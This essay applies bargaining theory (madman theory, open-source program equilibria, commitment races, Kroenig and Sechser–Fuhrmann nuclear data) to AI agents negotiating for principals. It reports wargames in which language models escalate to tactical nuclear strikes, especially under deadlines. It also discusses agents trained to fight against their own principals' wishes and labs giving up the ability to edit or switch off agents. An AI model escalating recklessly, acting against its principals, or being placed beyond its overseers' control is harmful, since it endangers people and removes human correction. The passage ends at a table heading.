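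Other scholars do find that a state's past behavior matters, mostly when it was toward the same adversary or in the same region. Even then, fighting for reputation can backfire. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2026) describes a theory by the political scientist Joshua Schwartz, in which a costly war, or one with few direct security interests at stake, leaves the public weary, and adversaries who notice this conclude that the country has less resolve than before.

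The two sides of this dispute are partly talking about different components of resolve. Payoffs change from one crisis to the next, so firmness in one is weak evidence of a side's risk limit in another. Temperament lasts longer, and past behavior is better evidence of it. Press's findings suggest that leaders give little weight to temperament when they judge other states. It may matter more with AI agents, because a model's trained dispositions stay fixed until its developer changes them, and an opponent can observe them in thousands of contests.

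Copies of one model also share a reputation. If the retailer's agent gives way under pressure, that is evidence that other copies with similar instructions will too. Suppose the agent stands firm and the retailer loses 10 on average in the resulting clash, but the clash makes opponents 1 percentage point more likely to yield in each of 200 later contests that other copies fight over prizes of 10. The later gains add up to 0.01 × 10 × 200 = 20, so the clash benefits the model's users as a group. But the retailer bears the whole loss, while the gains go to other principals. A developer that sold toughness as a feature might therefore train agents to fight when their own principals would prefer them to yield.

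### The madman theory

A leader who seems irrational might be believed when making a threat that no sensible person would carry out. The nuclear strategist Daniel Ellsberg made this argument in a 1959 lecture, and Richard Nixon later called it the "Madman Theory". McManus (2019), in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, finds two kinds of apparent madness in Ellsberg's lecture. The first is unpredictability, where the opponent thinks the blackmailer is at least 1 percent likely to take any action, including the one threatened. That can be enough if the opponent would lose so much in a disaster that it won't accept even a 1 percent risk. In the second, the blackmailer is consistent but has unusual payoffs, such as not caring what they would lose in a war.

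McManus adds a second distinction, between leaders who seem mad about one issue and those who seem mad about everything, and gives a case for each combination:

| | Mad about one issue | Mad about everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Weighs consequences, but has extreme preferences** | Hitler, early in the Sudetenland crisis | Saddam Hussein |
| **Does not weigh consequences** | Khrushchev, over Berlin | Qaddafi |

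McManus expects the first combination, extreme preferences on a single issue, to help most in bargaining over that issue. An opponent who gives way can hope that the demands will stop. British and French leaders hoped for this when they let Hitler take the Sudetenland in 1938, but they were wrong.

The statistical evidence is mostly against the madman theory. McManus (2021), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, corrected a coding error in an earlier analysis of leaders' reputations and the disputes between their countries. Leaders with a reputation for madness were more likely to become targets of military challenges. When they made challenges, a strong reputation for madness made the other side more likely to resist. McManus suggests that adversaries see little point in conceding because they don't trust such leaders to keep the peace afterward.

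In one exception, a slight reputation for madness made resistance less likely when the challenger held less than about 40 percent of the two countries' combined military capabilities. This roughly fits Schelling's logic, since a weak state has more need of a reputation for taking risks and is less frightening after it wins. But the result is suggestive at best, because only about 89 of the 759 cases involved a challenger with a slight reputation for madness, and the estimated effect of relative strength on that reputation's usefulness falls short of the usual 5 percent significance level.

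*Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz, 2023) found more support for the theory. In five survey experiments, perceived madness brought limited advantages against foreign adversaries and significant disadvantages at home. Experiments avoid a weakness of the historical data, in which leaders who seem mad also differ from others in many other ways. However, people answering a survey are not leaders in a crisis. In *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* (Responsible Statecraft, 2025), Schwartz argued that adversaries can also judge from domestic opposition how far a leader can go. Trump cut tariffs on China from 145 to 30 percent before winning any substantive concession, which suggested that he was less mad than he wanted to seem.

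Seitz and Talmadge (2025) argue in *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work* that a display of resolve can also fail because its target does not understand the demand. In 1969 Nixon raised the alert level of some nuclear forces to frighten the Soviet Union into pressing North Vietnam to negotiate. The Soviets noticed but could not tell what he wanted, and they may have thought the alert concerned their border conflict with China. Seitz and Talmadge also observe that a police officer who says "stop or I'll shoot" gets a better response than one who might shoot anyway.

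In a later chapter of his book, *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls*, Reiter argues that truly mad leaders of this kind don't reach power, and that pretending to be mad doesn't work. The first obstacle hardly applies to AI agents, because a principal can make an agent erratic with a line of instructions, but the other difficulties remain. An opponent has no reason to make concessions to an agent that might escalate at any moment anyway. An agent with an extreme attachment to one item and ordinary preferences about everything else should do better, if McManus is right about leaders. But its opponent would have to believe in the attachment, and an agent can easily claim one it doesn't have.

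### Code that an opponent can read

If an agent is software, its opponent might be able to inspect its disposition directly. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a way to analyze this, which *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. The two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

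The simplest example is CliqueBot, a program that *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes for the Prisoner's Dilemma. It cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. With the payoffs in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), two CliqueBots get 3 each. If one player switched to any other program, the other player's CliqueBot would defect and the player who switched would get at most 1, so cooperation is stable even in a game played once.

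CliqueBot is brittle because a one-character difference in the code makes two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. A less brittle program cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates outright and the chain ends. If the probability is 5 percent, the chain takes 20 runs on average. With three players, a run either cooperates outright or simulates both opponents, so it starts 1.9 new runs on average, and the number of simulations tends to grow without limit.

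A similar program could settle the contest for the slot. If both agents run code that yields to an exact copy and insists against anything else, they split the night and get 5 each, while a player who switched programs would get 0 at best. But *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* explains that every equilibrium of the original game is also an equilibrium of the program game, because players can submit programs that ignore their input. A program that always insists and one that always yields therefore also form an equilibrium, and readable code lets the insisting agent prove that it won't yield.

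The proof depends on the opponent's access to the code. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) assumes that each side can see the other's true operating procedures, and finds that even single games then have counterintuitive outcomes. In practice, an opponent would also need to know that the published program is the one running. Language models are harder to check because their behavior comes from billions of numerical weights and a prompt, with no short program to read. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models to infer what an opponent's code is meant to do, without proving anything about it. If two agents are copies of one model and one knows the other's prompt, it can run that prompt many times and see how often the agent insists.

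### Commitment races

A program that always insists wins if the opponent reads it in time and responds sensibly. If the opponent has already published such a program, the opponent wins. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) argues that agents who choose by consequences may therefore want to commit as soon as possible, and that commitments made too soon can end in disaster. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

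1. The contest resembles Chicken, so a party does best to yield to an opponent that is certain to insist.
2. A party can bind itself so firmly that it can't back out.
3. Its opponent learns of the commitment before making one of its own.
4. The opponent then does whatever has the best consequences for it, which is to yield.
5. Thinking takes time, and the other party may commit in the meantime.

The first four premises imply that the party that makes the first visible commitment wins. If the fifth also holds, each party gains by committing before it has thought about what to commit to.

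The payoffs from the contest for the slot show how strong the incentive to race is. Suppose that when both agents race to commit first, they commit at the same moment and clash with probability c, and otherwise each is equally likely to be first. If the other agent races, racing is worth 5(1 − c) − 10c = 5 − 15c and waiting is worth 0. If the other agent waits, racing is worth 10 and waiting is worth 5. Racing is therefore better whatever the other agent does if c is less than one third, although both would get 5 for certain if both waited. Heavier losses weaken this incentive. If the loser of a clash lost 1,000 instead of 30, racing would be the better reply to a racer only if c were below 1 percent.

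In one version of the problem, predicting the opponent is dangerous because an agent might learn that its opponent will insist, and would then have to yield. The agent may therefore prefer to commit before predicting what its opponent will do.

Each premise can be challenged, starting with the third. A commitment that nobody observes can't make anyone yield. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy the world if the country is attacked, but it hasn't announced the machine when an American general sends his bombers, so the machine can't deter him. Two agents that commit in private gain nothing from committing early, and they clash if both have committed to insist.

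Contrary to the fourth premise, an agent could also refuse to yield to an opponent that commits first. If the retailer's agent had a known policy of insisting against such opponents, it would lose 10 on average in each clash, but an opponent that knew of the policy would gain nothing by committing. However, the policy is also a commitment, and it works only if the opponent learns of it before committing, so the race to commit may start earlier. Conditional commitments, which bind one side only if the other does its part, might avoid this.

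As the calculation shows, the danger that both sides will commit to incompatible demands is also a reason for restraint. The demands may conflict only in part. If each side commits to taking 60 percent of a surplus, they overlap by a fifth of the total, but the whole surplus is wasted if neither side can back down. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that a superintelligent AI could avoid such collisions by not simulating its opponent until it had committed. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument and retreated to a narrower claim, that the proposed solution could keep a small overlap from escalating into disaster. Even if very capable systems found a way to avoid collisions, earlier systems or their designers might already have made irreversible commitments.

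The second premise may be the weakest for agents that work for someone else. The laboratory's agent may be unable to withdraw its claim, but the laboratory can usually edit the prompt or switch the agent off. An opponent that knows this can ignore the agent and pressure the laboratory. To make the commitment binding, the laboratory would have to give up its power to intervene, and it could then no longer keep the agent out of the wrong war that the leaders Reiter describes fear.

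## What nuclear crises show about arsenals and resolve

The closest historical evidence for testing models of brinkmanship and signaling comes from crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Each side could lose far more than the prize was worth, and one side often had many more weapons than the other. But there have been few such crises, and scholars still disagree about who won some of them.

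### Kroenig's twenty crises

Kroenig tested his theory that superiority raises resolve on 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001. They run from the Korean War to the standoff between India and Pakistan that began in 2001. Some crises involved several nuclear states, so they contain 26 pairs of opponents. Kroenig entered each pair twice, once from each side, which makes 52 directed pairs. He recorded whether each state won, counting compromise, stalemate and defeat as not winning.

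The state with the larger arsenal won in 14 of the 26 pairs (54 percent), and the state with the smaller one won in 4 (15 percent). If no pair had two winners, the other 8 had no winner.

States with larger arsenals might have won for other reasons, such as stronger armies. Kroenig therefore used a probit regression, a statistical model of yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate the effect of nuclear superiority while holding other measured factors constant, including conventional forces, the stakes, and whether a state had a secure second strike. The state with the larger arsenal had an estimated 64 percent chance of winning, compared with 6 percent for an otherwise similar state with the smaller one.

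The evidence on stakes was weaker. States nearer to the scene of a crisis won more often, which makes sense if they cared more about the result, but nearby states can also send troops more easily. Neither the measured gravity of the crisis nor conventional power made a clear difference. These results don't show that arsenals matter more than stakes. Researchers can count warheads at least roughly, but distance is only a crude guide to how much a government cares, and crude measures tend to make real effects look small.

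### How firm is the result?

In the draft paper *Survivability not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) reran the analysis and found the result much less certain than it had seemed. They first object to the double entries, because once we know that the United States beat the Soviet Union in a crisis, the Soviet entry for the same crisis adds no information. Kroenig had allowed for this by grouping related entries, but an error in the data produced 17 groups instead of 26.

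With the right groups, the standard error (a measure of how uncertain an estimate is) grew by about 43 percent. The p-value, which is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if superiority made no difference, rose from 0.003 to 0.039. The usual calculation also understates uncertainty when there are few groups. After a correction for that, the p-value was 0.072, which is above the conventional cutoff of 0.05. (The draft's text has 0.7198, a misprint of the 0.07198 in its own figure.)

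The corrections widened the ranges of effects that would fit the data but did not reduce the estimated effect of superiority. According to Higgins and colleagues, some of these ranges run from almost nothing to an increase of more than 80 percent in the probability of victory. A range that wide neither confirms nor refutes Kroenig's theory.

Higgins and colleagues then questioned the cases themselves. France appears in the Berlin Wall crisis of 1961, although Kroenig's own data give it zero weapons at the time. Israel appears in the Six-Day War of 1967, although the CIA director told the National Security Council in May of that year that there were no nuclear weapons in the area. For India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2001, it is unclear which side was superior. Estimates for that period ranged from practically nothing to 90 weapons for India and from 24 to 90 for Pakistan.

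They also changed three outcomes:

| Crisis | Kroenig's outcome | Proposed outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Korean War, 1950** | Stalemate | Soviet victory | The United States failed to obtain North Korea's surrender |
| **Ussuri River, 1969** | Soviet victory | Stalemate | Chinese troops stayed on the disputed island |
| **Taiwan Strait, 1995** | American victory | Stalemate | China achieved some of its aims, and may never have meant to invade |

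These changes matter because there are so few cases. If superiority made no difference and each decided pair were a coin toss, the superior side would win at least 14 of 18 only about 1.5 percent of the time. The three changes reduce its record from 14 wins and 4 losses to 12 wins and 5 losses, and it would do at least that well by chance about 7 percent of the time. Both percentages make the evidence for the theory look stronger than it is, because they treat pairs from the same crisis as independent.

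Kroenig had already answered some of these doubts. He reported that the result did not depend on any single crisis and that it held when he controlled for conventional power and for the way states select themselves into crises. In an online debate about the article, he defended the International Crisis Behavior database, the source of most of his outcomes, as having "stood the test of time". Higgins and colleagues replied that Kroenig had changed several of its outcomes himself, including those for Korea and the Ussuri River. But they were selective too, restoring the database's outcomes for those two crises but rejecting its outcome for the Taiwan Strait, which matches Kroenig's. Once they used the wider estimates of uncertainty, the result no longer held if any one of many crises was removed.

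To measure how much the disputed cases matter, Higgins and colleagues gave each of their corrections some probability of being right. They generated 200 versions of the data by applying each correction at random with that probability, reran the regression on each, and combined the results. If each correction had even a 5 percent chance of being right, the effect of superiority was no longer significant at the looser cutoff of 0.10. That is less damaging than it sounds, because the p-value was already 0.072 before they changed any case. It is more telling that restoring only the database's verdicts on Korea and the Ussuri River had the same result at a probability of about 50 percent.

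The hardest problem to fix is that the states with more nuclear weapons nearly always had stronger conventional forces too. The only exceptions were the United States and the Soviet Union in the Angolan and Afghan crises. To separate the two kinds of power, a researcher would want to compare, for example, conventionally strong democracies that had the smaller nuclear arsenal with those that had the larger. The data contain none with the smaller arsenal, so the regression can only extrapolate how one would have fared. When Higgins and colleagues measured conventional superiority as a yes or no instead of a share of the two sides' capabilities, the p-value for nuclear superiority rose to 0.383.

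States with a secure second-strike capability won more often in every version of the analysis that Higgins and colleagues compared, and the effect was statistically significant at the 0.05 level in all but two. They explain this with Kroenig's own theory. A state whose arsenal might not survive a first strike has more to fear from escalation, so it has less resolve. But if both sides can retaliate with certainty, extra weapons do little to reduce either side's expected loss. The second-strike finding held up better than Kroenig's, but it comes from the same few crises, and Higgins and colleagues call it tentative.

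### Holding on is different from taking

In the same 2013 issue of *International Organization*, the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a conclusion that seems to contradict Kroenig's. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, they found that nuclear superiority does not make *compellence* more likely to succeed. Compellence means using a threat to make an opponent change what it is doing, rather than to deter it from acting.

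They extended the work in a 2017 book, which Perkovich (2017) reviewed in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*. The book covers 210 threats from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded a change from another and backed the demand with military force. A threat counted as successful if the target complied before the challenger had to use force. Nuclear-armed states succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for states without nuclear weapons. Against targets without nuclear weapons, nuclear-armed states succeeded only 16 percent of the time.

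The failures include American demands that Iraq leave Kuwait in 1990 and British demands that Argentina leave the Falkland Islands in 1982. Three of the nuclear states' ten successes come from one event, the withdrawal of Serbian heavy weapons from around Sarajevo, counted once each for the United States, Britain and France. The ten also include the restoration of Haiti's elected president in 1994. As Perkovich notes, it is hard to take such cases seriously as evidence about nuclear coercion.

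These figures don't show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. The nuclear states made only about 50 of the threats. If the threats were independent and nuclear weapons had no effect, a gap this large in either direction would still appear about one time in ten. Powerful states may also make harder demands. The more secure conclusion is that Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for a large coercive advantage from nuclear weapons and did not find one.

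They give three reasons why nuclear compellence is difficult. First, a nuclear attack is a poor way to seize territory or free hostages, and a target that has defied a believable threat of conventional attack is unlikely to yield to a less believable nuclear one. Second, using nuclear weapons for gain would provoke sanctions, isolation and perhaps war. Third, the target tends to have more resolve because it is trying to keep what it has, and people usually run larger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, as the challenger is trying to do.

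This third reason helps reconcile the two studies. In the Berlin crises of 1958 and 1961, the Soviet Union demanded that Western forces leave West Berlin, but they stayed. Sechser and Fuhrmann count this as a failed Soviet threat. Kroenig counts which side prevailed, so a successful defense is a win for the side with the larger arsenal. Nuclear superiority could help a state hold what it has without helping it take anything. This is consistent with another part of the book, which found that in 348 territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995, nuclear states won concessions 35 percent of the time and other states 36 percent.

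But Perkovich reports Sechser and Fuhrmann's view that the Western powers prevailed in Berlin because they were defending the status quo, not because of the nuclear balance. The United States was defending the status quo and also had nuclear superiority, so the outcome fits either explanation. The Soviet Union started the crisis despite its nuclear inferiority, which does not fit well with the idea that leaders act on the balance of arsenals.

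Neither dataset is mainly a record of nuclear threats. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* and its successor examine whether owning nuclear weapons makes a state's demands more effective. *Compelling with the Bomb*, a 2024 draft by Downes and Glaser, counts how often a nuclear state combined a demand for change with an open or implied threat to use nuclear weapons. This happened in only 12 percent of the threats by nuclear states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, and in 17 percent of Kroenig's cases. Kroenig's side replies that nuclear weapons affect every crisis between nuclear states, whether or not anyone mentions them.

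The three studies therefore count different things:

| | What counts as a case | Number | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kroenig | One state's part in a crisis with another nuclear state | 52 | Superior 54%, inferior 15% |
| **Sechser and Fuhrmann** | Any state's demand for change, backed by force | 210 | Nuclear 20%, other 32% |
| Downes and Glaser | A demand for change, backed by a nuclear threat | 10 | 30% |

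### Why observed crises can hide the effect of power

Weak states that expect to lose may give way before there is any crisis to record. Imagine two powerful states, one much stronger than its opponents and the other only slightly stronger. Each has 100 disputes:

| | Much stronger | Slightly stronger |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponent yields before a crisis** | 80 | 20 |
| **Crises** | 20 | 80 |
| **Crises won** | 10 | 40 |
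| **Share of crises won** | 50% | 50% |
| **Share of all disputes won** | 90% | 60% |

The extra strength won 30 more disputes, but a researcher who studied only the crises would conclude that it was worthless. A much stronger state drives out all but the most determined opponents. Those that stay in care enough to make up for their weakness, like the weak side with triple stakes in the earlier table of risk limits, so the crises that follow are even contests.

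Downes and Glaser take this idea, *selection into crises*, from Fearon, who argued that states account for what they can see of each other's forces and interests when they decide whether to enter a crisis. Those factors should then have no further direct effect on who backs down. The outcome should depend instead on information that the sides reveal during the crisis, mostly through costly signals.

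Selection helps explain why Sechser and Fuhrmann found so little benefit from nuclear weapons. If easy targets gave in to nuclear states before being threatened, the recorded threats would be those made against difficult targets. Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for signs that nuclear states made threats only when the stakes were highest and found none, although other scholars have criticized their measure of stakes.

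Selection is less of a problem for Kroenig's finding than it might appear. If weak states stay in a crisis only when they are unusually determined, the recorded crises should make superiority look less useful than it is. A correlation that holds despite this bias would suggest that superiority has a larger effect on disputes in general. Higgins and colleagues' doubts about whether there is a reliable correlation are therefore more serious than the selection problem. Kroenig controls for selection, but this can't remove the bias completely because nobody can measure the resolve of states that stayed out.

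Selection can also inflate the challenger's apparent success rate. A state that expects its target to resist may make no threat, and the recorded threats would then be aimed at targets likely to yield. Downes and Glaser accept that this could bias their own cases toward success.

They are less worried about concessions that states make quietly before any nuclear threat. They argue that a nuclear threat would be believable only over something important, and that a major concession would be easy to notice. Besides, a target would usually do better to wait, since the threat might never come and the target could still concede if it did. This argument is reasonable for states that give up something they hold, but it is less reassuring about states that never make a claim because they expect a stronger rival to resist it, since unmade claims leave little trace.

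### When should the balance of arsenals matter?

*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser, 2026) centrally argues that if states consider the nuclear balance before entering a crisis, it should matter most when one of them has failed to do so. A target that expects a nuclear threat can stay out of the crisis, so if it enters anyway, the outcome can't be predicted from the two sides' forces. When the threat is a surprise, the target has to start taking the arsenals into account during the crisis, so they should affect what it does next.

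The clearest surprise was in August 1945. Japan did not know the United States had an atomic bomb, so it could not have allowed for one when it chose to keep fighting. After the bombing of Hiroshima, President Truman threatened more such attacks unless Japan surrendered. In their 2024 draft, Downes and Glaser count this threat as a success, although the Soviet Union invaded Manchuria three days after Hiroshima and historians still dispute whether the bombing or the invasion mattered more.

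Surprise does not help a state that lacks the capability or the motive to follow through on a threat. In 1956 the Soviet leader Nikolai Bulganin sent Britain and France letters that hinted at rocket attacks unless they stopped their assault on Egypt. Moscow had stayed out of the Suez crisis until then. It had less at stake than they did, and it could not yet carry out a nuclear strike on either country. British leaders were not greatly alarmed, and most historians attribute the British and French withdrawal to American economic pressure.

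The Cuban missile crisis shows how hard it is to sort cases into types. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev thought he could install nuclear missiles in Cuba before the United States found them, so he didn't expect a nuclear crisis. But the crisis went through several rounds of signals, as the United States blockaded the island, prepared to invade it and raised the alert level of its nuclear forces.

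Khrushchev decided on October 25, 1962, to offer to withdraw the missiles from Cuba because he believed that an American invasion was near and that a conventional war would become a nuclear one. News of the highest American alert had not yet reached him, so it can't explain the decision. He at first asked only for a promise not to invade, because an attack seemed imminent. When no attack came, he also asked for the removal of American missiles from Turkey, and President Kennedy privately agreed.

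This is close to Schelling's picture of brinkmanship. The role of the balance of arsenals is much less clear. The United States had an enormous lead, but Kennedy expected a nuclear war to do the country more damage than the stakes could justify. Downes and Glaser count the crisis as an American success, though they accept that both leaders made concessions.

In the 1969 border crisis between China and the Soviet Union, both sides had time to consider the nuclear danger. In March, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on an island in the Ussuri River and killed about 30 soldiers. The Soviet Union wanted China to return to border talks. In June, Soviet bombers practiced attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites, but China still refused to talk. In August, Soviet diplomats asked other governments how they would react to a strike on the real sites. After the director of the CIA leaked the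 inquiry, Chinese leaders began to fear an imminent attack, and China agreed to talks.

The Soviet Union had far more nuclear weapons during both threats, so its superiority alone can't explain why one failed and the other worked. The successful threat seems to have worked because its signal was more alarming. This is the best case for the view that signals decide a crisis between well-matched opponents, but it is also the only one that Downes and Glaser say followed a long path of escalation.

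Of the four threats that Downes and Glaser class at least partly as surprises, two succeeded. Of the six other threats, one did. Surprises therefore succeeded more often, as they expected, but moving Cuba to the other group would make the success rates nearly equal, at one in three and two in seven. The theory makes good sense of the individual cases, but there are too few to test it statistically.

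Downes and Glaser also argue that, even after a surprise, a lead in warheads helps only if it gives a state a real advantage in the damage it can do and avoid. It doesn't help if both sides have large forces that would survive an attack, which agrees with what Higgins and colleagues found about secure second strikes. A state's conventional strength can also weaken its nuclear threats, since an opponent will doubt that it would use nuclear weapons when its army could easily achieve the same goal.

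*Threading the Needle* gives conventional forces a larger role, but the restraint that keeps a limited operation below the nuclear threshold also makes the operation harder to win. A target can leave the challenger even less room by adopting a nuclear posture that threatens early escalation. Successful coercion of this kind should therefore be rare, and nuclear superiority should have only a limited role. Texas National Security Review interviewed the article's author, Tyler Bowen of the US Naval War College, in *Conventional Options Theory in the New Nuclear Era* (2026).

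India faced this difficulty in 2001 and 2002. After a terrorist attack on its parliament, India sent 800,000 troops to the border and demanded that Pakistan stop supporting militant groups. Pakistan had prepared its nuclear forces for first use. The Indian troops waited at the border for months. Downes and Glaser judge that India got only superficial concessions, which Pakistan soon took back.

The political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald, in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), offer a broader way to sort these cases. They ask how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first, and how far leaders can control escalation:

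| | Leaders can control escalation | Leaders can't fully control it |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong incentive to strike first** | Staircase | Firestorm |
| **Weak incentive to strike first** | Stability–instability | Brinkmanship |

Schelling's model belongs in the bottom right corner, where resolve should matter most. Arsenals should matter more in the top row, because a state gains most from striking first when it can destroy much of its opponent's force. In the bottom left corner, neither side has much reason to fear nuclear use, so conventional power is more likely to decide the result. A study that pools all four types, as Kroenig's does, averages over situations in which superiority should have quite different effects.

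### How to tell resolve from victory

Greater resolve can explain a weaker side's win only if there is evidence of that resolve besides the win itself. Otherwise the claim is true by definition and explains nothing, because whichever side won would be called the more resolved.

The Berlin crises show how easily a measure of resolve can include the outcome it is meant to explain. Downes and Glaser attribute the Soviet failure partly to weak signals. Khrushchev extended his deadlines, softened his demands and finally dropped them, so American officials doubted his threat. The early retreats are useful evidence because officials saw them before the crisis ended. But the final retreat is the defeat itself, so counting it as a sign of low resolve would be circular.

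Researchers can avoid this circular reasoning by measuring stakes or expected losses before a crisis, as Kroenig tried to do with nearness. But the better measures of how much leaders cared, such as minutes of meetings and private letters, often become available only decades later and only for some countries. Memoirs are less reliable. Perkovich points out that Truman claimed to have forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946 with a nuclear threat that he never made.

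Researchers could also use signals during a crisis to measure resolve, provided they record the signals without looking at who won. This measure is still indirect. A side may take a large risk because it has no milder option, as in Kenkel and Schram's second example, or a small one because it correctly expects its opponent to quit.

Even the outcome of a crisis can be disputed. Kroenig counts the Ussuri River crisis as a Soviet victory, although the database he used lists it as a stalemate. Downes and Glaser find two threats in the crisis, one that failed and one they count as a success because China agreed to talk. They report that Sechser and Fuhrmann count the second threat as a failure because China made no concessions in the talks. The disagreement is about what the Soviet Union wanted, which statistical correction cannot settle.

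### What carries over to AI agents

The percentages from nuclear crises do not transfer to AI agents. They come from a few governments, mostly two superpowers and their allies, whose leaders had their own lives and countries at risk. Most commercial disputes also lack anything like a secure second strike or the taboo against nuclear weapons.

The selection problem does carry over to AI agents. Suppose the operator of the computing cluster logs only the nights on which the retailer's and the laboratory's agents both insist. If the laboratory's agent quietly withdraws on most other nights, the two sides might win equally often on the logged nights even though the retailer gets the slot nearly every night. The operator can fix this by also logging withdrawals and, where an agent's records show them, requests it considered but never made, which historians can rarely do.

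Experiments can go further than studies of historical crises, which can't be rerun with different arsenals. The experimenter decides who enters the contest, and can assign the two agents to the stronger and weaker roles at random, switch the roles, and repeat the contest with only the stakes changed.

An experimenter could also measure an agent's resolve before it meets an opponent. The agent would choose between a certain loss and a gamble on the contested prize, and the experimenter would raise the risk of disaster until the agent preferred the certain loss. If agents that accept more risk on this test then win more contests, the result isn't circular, because their resolve was measured before the contests. The assigned payoffs alone would not be enough to measure resolve, since a reckless agent accepts more risk than they justify. An agent may also behave differently under pressure from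 an opponent, so the test would need to be checked against real contests.

A large number of runs can give a false sense of certainty, much as the double entries did in Kroenig's data. A thousand contests between copies of the same two models in one scenario can show accurately how those models behave in that scenario. But they provide little evidence about whether stronger or more resolute agents win in general, because all thousand share the same trained habits and the same prompt. Testing another pair of models or a different scenario would do more to answer that question than another thousand runs.

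## How AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers can repeat a simulated crisis between language models as often as they like and record everything the models write. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) staged 21 simulated nuclear crises between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. Over 329 turns in total, the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

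Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, described an earlier wargame in which all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict and sometimes used nuclear weapons. The most escalatory model was the only one whose developer had not trained it with human feedback, a method that rewards the answers people prefer. The experiment took place in 2024 and included early versions of ChatGPT and Claude, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). Payne also cites a comparison in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. He objects that such studies mostly test single decisions or use simple payoffs, which leaves no time for reputations to form.

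### How the game works

One model leads State Alpha and the other leads State Beta, which loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads to Beta's 347, but only 16 army divisions to Beta's 140. The game converts these forces into fighting power, giving Alpha about 57 percent of the nuclear total and 39 percent of the conventional total. In the prompts, Alpha's leader is cautious, while Beta's is unpredictable and willing to take risks.

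Each turn, a model assesses the situation, forecasts its opponent's next move, and then chooses a signal and an action. The signal is a public statement of what the model intends to do, but the action may differ. Both sides move at the same time, and neither sees the other's signal until the turn is over. A signal therefore can't make an opponent back down in the same turn, but it goes into a record that the opponent can use to judge later signals.

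The models choose actions from a ladder of 30 rungs, which they see only as verbal descriptions. Payne scores the rungs from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Limited nuclear use scores 450, and a threat to destroy cities scores 850. The side that chooses the higher rung gains territory, and it gains more when the gap is wider. A lead of 5 points wins the game outright.

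Each move at or above the first nuclear rungs also has a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that raises it by one to three rungs. Only the side that made the move learns that the escalation was accidental.

Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, at which the side holding more territory won.

### Who won, with and without deadlines

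These are the results of the games between different models:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open-ended games won** | 6 of 6 (100%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| **Deadline games won** | 2 of 6 (33%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| **All games won** | 8 of 12 (67%) | 6 of 12 (50%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |

GPT-5.2 lost all three of its open-ended games against Claude and won all three of their deadline games. Its average action rose from 78 in open-ended games, roughly a full-scale conventional assault, to 200 in deadline games, which is above the level for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. The other two models' averages hardly changed. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every deadline game.

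Claude Sonnet 4, the overall winner, was the oldest of the three models. *Trigger-Happy AI?* points out that Anthropic had released a successor to it months before GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash came out. A newer model evidently doesn't always win such a contest, but the ranking depends on the mix of games. In the deadline games alone, GPT-5.2 came first and Claude last.

Each model played only twelve games. If GPT-5.2's six wins had been spread at random across its twelve games, all six would have been in deadline games about 3 percent of the time. Claude's reversal is just as improbable, but it isn't independent evidence, because Claude played six of its twelve games against GPT-5.2. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but it can't be ruled out.

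Whether the deadlines caused the change is less clear, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different storylines. The open-ended scenarios were about alliances and shifts of power. In two of the four deadline scenarios, the state was threatened with destruction, and in one of these the models were told that success required decisive nuclear action before the opponent was ready. The stakes and instructions changed along with the time limit, and Payne accepts that he can't fully separate their effects.

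Two observations suggest that the deadline itself mattered. In a deadline scenario that concerned only mining rights, GPT-5.2 won both of its games. On the last turn of one, it wrote that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat" and launched a tactical strike. Payne also mentions early rounds without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back even when it was told that survival required striking first.

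A deadline gives a player more reason to escalate. With many turns left, a player can give ground and win it back later. On the last turn, holding back means giving up the prize, and the opponent can no longer retaliate if the player escalates. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* found a similar effect in ten-round cooperation games, though it varied by model. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round.

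### How a reputation for restraint worked

Payne compared what each model announced with what it did, and recorded how its opponents rated it:

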